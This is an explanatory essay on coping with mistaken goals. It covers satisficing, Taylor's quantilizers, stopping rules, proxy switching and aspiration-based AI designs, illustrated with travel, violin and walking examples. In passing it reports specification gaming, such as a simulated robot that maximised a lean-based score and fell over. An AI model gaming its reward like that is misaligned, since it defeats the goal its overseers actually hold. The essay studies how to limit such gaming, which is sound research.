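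Alice also cares about money, the law and her safety, but she didn't mention them because she wasn't expecting plans that would put them at risk. Bob thought of taxis and trains first because people use them often, partly because they are cheap, legal and safe. His first ideas were therefore compatible with concerns missing from his instructions, but he lost this advantage as he moved on to stranger ones. Common options are not always good, though. If everyone at a conservatory practises through pain, a student who copies them will injure herself too.

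Cotton-Barratt suggests that Bob could ask Alice what else matters, take the first fairly good option, or collect several good options and choose the one that feels best. Asking is the obvious choice if he can reach her. But the violinist has nobody to ask who knows what her own goal leaves out, so she may need to limit her search instead.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed an approach that he later named satisficing. It criticised economists for assuming that people have stable, well-organised preferences and can calculate which action will satisfy them best. A satisficer instead sets an aspiration level, examines options as they turn up, and takes the first that reaches it. She can raise the level if good options are easy to find and lower it if none appears.

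Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are acceptable. That is right if he has both offers at once and they are otherwise equal. But Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who accepts $16,000 in that situation gives up only the chance of a better offer, which he would have to wait for.

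Another reply is that when the goal may be mistaken, getting a higher score may use up things the score leaves out. Bob's faster plans used up money and safety that he wasn't counting.

Satisficing can beat endless searching even when the goal is correct. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents who try strategies at random until one satisfies them, and then keep it. Agents who are always satisfied get only the average reward, because they keep whatever they try first, and so do agents who are never satisfied, because they keep nothing. Agents in between do better. Suppose a visitor has ten nights in a town where restaurants are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in quality. If she keeps returning to the first one she tries, or never returns to any, she averages 5 a night. If she keeps returning to the first one that scores above 7, she averages about 7.4.

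The level that counts as good enough must be within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its average result is above or below that level. Suppose one café averages 7, another averages 6, and a customer has gone to the better one 70% of the time. With a level of 6.5, the better café has a positive score that grows as she goes there more, so she settles on it. With a level of 8, the better café scores 0.7 × −1 = −0.7 and the worse one scores 0.3 × −2 = −0.6. The worse one now scores higher, so she switches to it. She will keep switching as long as both cafés average below the level.

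A person can at least check whether an option meets their aspiration level. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out that an agent can observe how far its rewards fall short of its aspiration, but not how far they fall short of the best possible. The customer can tell that her lunch was disappointing without knowing how good the best lunch in town is.

Satisficing gives weaker protection against a mistaken goal. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents satisficing with a utility function that equals 1 above the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. An agent who maximises the expected value of this function maximises her chance of exceeding the aspiration level, which can also lead to extreme actions. If Bob wants to be as sure as possible of getting Alice there within 100 minutes, he might book the taxi and keep a helicopter waiting in case of traffic.

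The order of the search also matters. If Bob had thought of the helicopter first, it would have passed the test and he would have stopped there. In the earlier happiness and beauty example, an agent who aims for a happiness of 3.5 instead of the maximum has enough resources left for any amount of beauty up to about 3.12. Total value could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.62, depending on how she reaches her target. A modest target leaves room for what the goal omits, but she still needs a reason not to interfere with it.

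A reader of Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* considered teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If the bonus stops growing above a certain score, good teachers who care about learning can earn it without teaching to the test, but bad teachers will still teach to the test to improve their chances. Carey replied that nothing yet guaranteed a limit on how far the teachers would exploit the measure.

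### Choosing at random from the better ordinary options

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) uses the knowledge in common options more directly. It needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people usually do in a given situation, and a fraction q. It then works as follows:

1. Rank the ordinary actions by how well they score on the goal.
2. Keep the top fraction q, counting each action by how common it is.
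3. Choose at random from those, with commoner actions more likely.

We can limit the expected harm without knowing which actions are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and h(a) the harm it does that the goal ignores. Discarding the lower-scoring actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is never negative, we can multiply by it and add up over all actions:

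Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary travel plans does hidden harm equivalent to £50,000 and the rest do none. Ordinary behaviour does £50 of harm on average. If the harmful plan is among the fastest tenth, the quantilizer picks it once in 100 times, for an average of £500. If the harmful plan is the fastest, a maximiser picks it every time and does £50,000 of harm.

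A smaller q gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. In the following invented example, the scores of ordinary actions are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the average score minus the most hidden harm that the bound allows, for two levels of ordinary harm.

| q | Average score | Guaranteed value if ordinary harm is 0.1 | Guaranteed value if ordinary harm is 0.3 |
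|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.33 | −27.33 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth improves the average score by about half but allows ten times as much harm. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a better score.

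Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't, either maximising or copying ordinary behaviour gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither has a limit, only copying gives any guarantee.

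Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the ordinary behaviour. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks by the true measure. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, one of which was a pinball game that met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had learned from a limited number of games and only approximated the ideal method.

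Repeated decisions weaken the limit on harm. Someone who makes ten decisions, each with q = 0.5, can make a harmful sequence of actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would normally be. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also asks where a trustworthy distribution comes from and how to choose the level of risk. Lowering q may seem to improve results until it suddenly leads to failure. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could learn to set its own threshold.

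A violinist could apply the idea loosely by looking at how other good students live and copying one of the more ambitious ones. She would avoid plans that nobody has survived, but she could still suffer the harms that are common among ambitious students.

### Stopping when things get worse

A person can also pursue a goal as hard as she likes until it starts doing harm. In one version, which Neth calls "chill optimization", she chooses the best available proxy, improves it until life seems to be getting worse, and then stops to look for a better one. She needs only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. On the gentlest route in the happiness and beauty example, an agent whose true utility starts at 6 could stop near 6.58 instead of continuing until it falls to 4.25. On a route where true utility falls from the start, she would stop almost at once, gaining nothing but losing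 little.

Neth raises three problems with this strategy. One is that people may be unable to tell whether true utility is falling, especially if it depends on things they can't measure. This problem is worse for someone like Nguyen's academic, who judged how well her work was going by her citations.

The effects may also be delayed. If a walker increases her daily steps by 1,000 each week and an overworked shin takes five weeks to hurt, she will be 5,000 steps a day past the safe level before she has any reason to stop. Other causes may also produce or hide the same symptoms. A violinist who feels miserable in November may be practising too much, or may be unhappy because of the time of year. A good summer may hide the harm her practice is doing.

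Karwowski and colleagues developed a stopping rule that doesn't require observing true utility. It needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. In the fenced-field example, where the only instruction is to go north, the rule is to stop when each metre walked leads less than sin θ metres north.

Suppose a walker is heading north, but her true goal may lie up to 45° to either side. She stops when each metre walked gains her less than about 0.71 metres north (sin 45°). Walking due north gains a metre per metre, so she continues. Following a fence west-north-west gains only 0.38 metres north per metre, so she stops. This is right if her true goal is north-east, but she would also stop at a fence running east-north-east, which would have taken her closer to that goal.

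In simulations, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was closer to the true goal. If someone is overconfident about her goal and sets θ too low, the rule may stop too late to help.

### Changing the measure on the way

A person who stops pursuing one proxy can switch to another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule for switching uses a feature's sensitivity, which is the true utility that more of the feature adds, relative to the extra resources it uses. At each stage, the proxy should include the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while all other features stay fixed. The agent then moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and changes the proxy as the sensitivities change. Under their Compactness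 condition, this leads to the best feasible state.

For example, suppose that true utility is the sum of happiness, beauty and friendship, and that a feature at level s uses 2ˢ units of resources. An agent starts with happiness at 4, friendship at 3 and beauty at 2, which uses 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 units and is worth 9. Beauty has the highest sensitivity and happiness the lowest, so she maximises their sum and keeps friendship at 3. This brings happiness and beauty to about 3.32 each and raises the total to 9.64. Friendship now has the highest sensitivity, so the next proxy includes it. Continuing in this way brings all three features to about 3.22 and the total to 9.67, the maximum.

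Neth objects that the agent would have to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. The agent would also have to hold constant features that she may be unable to observe. Neth still thinks that changing proxies can help. A walker might aim for steps in spring and sleep in autumn, which would at least keep either from crowding out the other for years. But rotating among steps, sleep and diet won't protect a friendship if friendship is never one of the targets.

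### A target range

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) presents work from SatisfIA, a project on AI systems that aim for a target range instead of a maximum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system. A person might ask it for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The system has no reason to get an eleventh piece or to force the price down to a cent.

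With a single measure, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Work out which average totals are still achievable after each possible action.
2. Choose a candidate action freely, for example because it seems safe.
3. If that action would lead to too low or too high a total, pair it with one that errs in the other direction.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average into the target range.
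5. Adjust the target in the light of what happens, and repeat.

For example, if the target is 6 and the system can choose between a cautious action that leads to 4 and a bolder one that leads to 9, it takes the cautious action 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any achievable target on average. Individual results can still vary widely, so they suggest preferring actions that keep the variation small.

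The system could also use the freedom in step 2 to avoid actions that could make its surroundings very unpredictable, or to stay close to a default way of behaving. In the happiness and beauty example, an agent who has to reach a happiness of 3.5 but otherwise stays close to her starting point of (3, 3) can keep all her beauty, for a total of 6.5. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety criteria, since that could bring back the problem the criteria are meant to avoid.

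Their own simulations tested whether the method is practical to compute, not whether it prevents harm. The computation seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of measures. Other SatisfIA simulations came closer to testing for harm. An agent shopped for a household whose tastes it knew only roughly, and the researchers ranked its possible budgets by estimated value. With moderate errors in the estimates, the top-ranked budget was the best choice on average. With much larger errors, true value rose until about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so always choosing the budget at that percentile would have been better than choosing the top-ranked one. Whether restraint helped depended on the size of the errors, which a real shopper might not know.

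### When restraint does more harm than good

If the goal was right all along, restraint gives up value for nothing. Suppose holding back loses C when the goal is right and prevents a loss of H when it is mistaken. With a probability p that it is mistaken, holding back is better on average when

pH > (1 − p)C

If C is 2 and H is 20, a 10% chance of a mistake is enough to justify holding back. If C is 20 and H is 2, the chance has to exceed 91%.

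Restraint makes the most sense when the possible harm is large and permanent. A violinist who practises too little this year can practise more next year, but she may never recover from a serious wrist injury. Restraint makes less sense when success requires passing a high threshold, as at a conservatory audition. Cotton-Barratt's example of a goal worth pursuing hard is winning the final of a chess tournament with a large prize. The rules are clear, and a player is very unlikely to discover halfway through that he had the wrong goal.

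Cotton-Barratt also recommends searching hard when options may differ enormously. If the best charity does a hundred times as much good as a typical one, a donor who stops at the first charity that seems above average may give up most of the good her money could do. One commenter on the post replied that if results vary so much with the factors a person has considered, they may vary just as much with factors she has overlooked. This gives the donor reason to examine a charity with an extraordinary score more closely, but little reason to choose a mediocre one instead.

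### Deciding how hard to try

We can see someone who turns down a higher-scoring plan as applying instrumental rationality to the choice of how hard to search, even though she seems to be acting against it. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach by subtracting a penalty for planning from an agent's utility. The agent stops planning when the gain from a little more planning would not exceed the added penalty. Under certain assumptions, this rule is optimal.

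This rule prevents wasted effort, but not the harm from a mistaken goal. If Bob can save Alice three minutes by spending one more minute on the phone, the rule has him continue, even if saving those minutes requires a car chase. For him to hold back for the right reason, his calculation would have to include the harm his search might do, as in the table of guaranteed values. In the title of a 2015 post listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, Taylor similarly described quantilizers as maximising expected utility subject to a conservative limit on cost.

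Not every kind of restraint maximises expected utility. A random choice among several plans is worth the average of those plans, so it can't be better than the best of them. If Bob could estimate the hidden harm of each plan, he should subtract it from the plan's score and choose the plan with the highest result. Choosing at random makes sense when he has some idea how much harm ordinary plans do on average but can't tell which ones do it, and wants a guarantee that holds in the worst case, which is a more cautious standard than expected utility.

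The disagreement is also partly about words, since we can describe any behaviour as maximising something after the fact. *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* avoids this by defining a maximiser as an agent that decides by searching for the action that scores highest on a given objective. By that definition, a satisficer isn't a maximiser, even if a clever maximiser would have advised her to satisfice.

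Deciding how much effort to put into a goal can start a regress. To decide how long to search for a house, a family has to estimate what more searching would gain. The estimate also takes time, so they have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on. If each level of this takes a tenth as long as the one below, ten hours of searching adds only about 1.1 hours of deliberation in total. In practice, the family will stop after one or two levels.

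Missing the best amount of effort at each level often makes little difference to the result, too. Cotton-Barratt considers someone who does an activity 10% better each time she doubles the time she spends reflecting on its purpose. The calculation implies that she should spend about 12% of her time reflecting, but that anything from 3% to 30% gets her at least 90% of the best result, so she has little reason to work out the figure precisely.

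A regress about error is harder to stop. The violinist may doubt her goal, then her estimate of how mistaken it could be, and each new check could also be wrong. In the table for quantilizers, if she thinks ordinary harm is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, she will choose q = 0.2 and may end up slightly worse off than with no harm and an average score. With q = 0.5, she would have had a positive guarantee in both cases. She therefore doesn't need an exact estimate if she uses more restraint than her estimate implies, though she still needs to know roughly how bad the harm could be.

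A commenter on *nostalgebraist Recursive Goodhart's Law* thinks people can usually work out where a measure is good enough, but that good triggers for checking it again are harder to find. Before she becomes attached to a rising step count, a walker could decide to stop adding steps if her shin hurts two days running, or if she sleeps less than seven hours a night for a week. She could also ask a friend who doesn't care about her step count to hold her to these limits.
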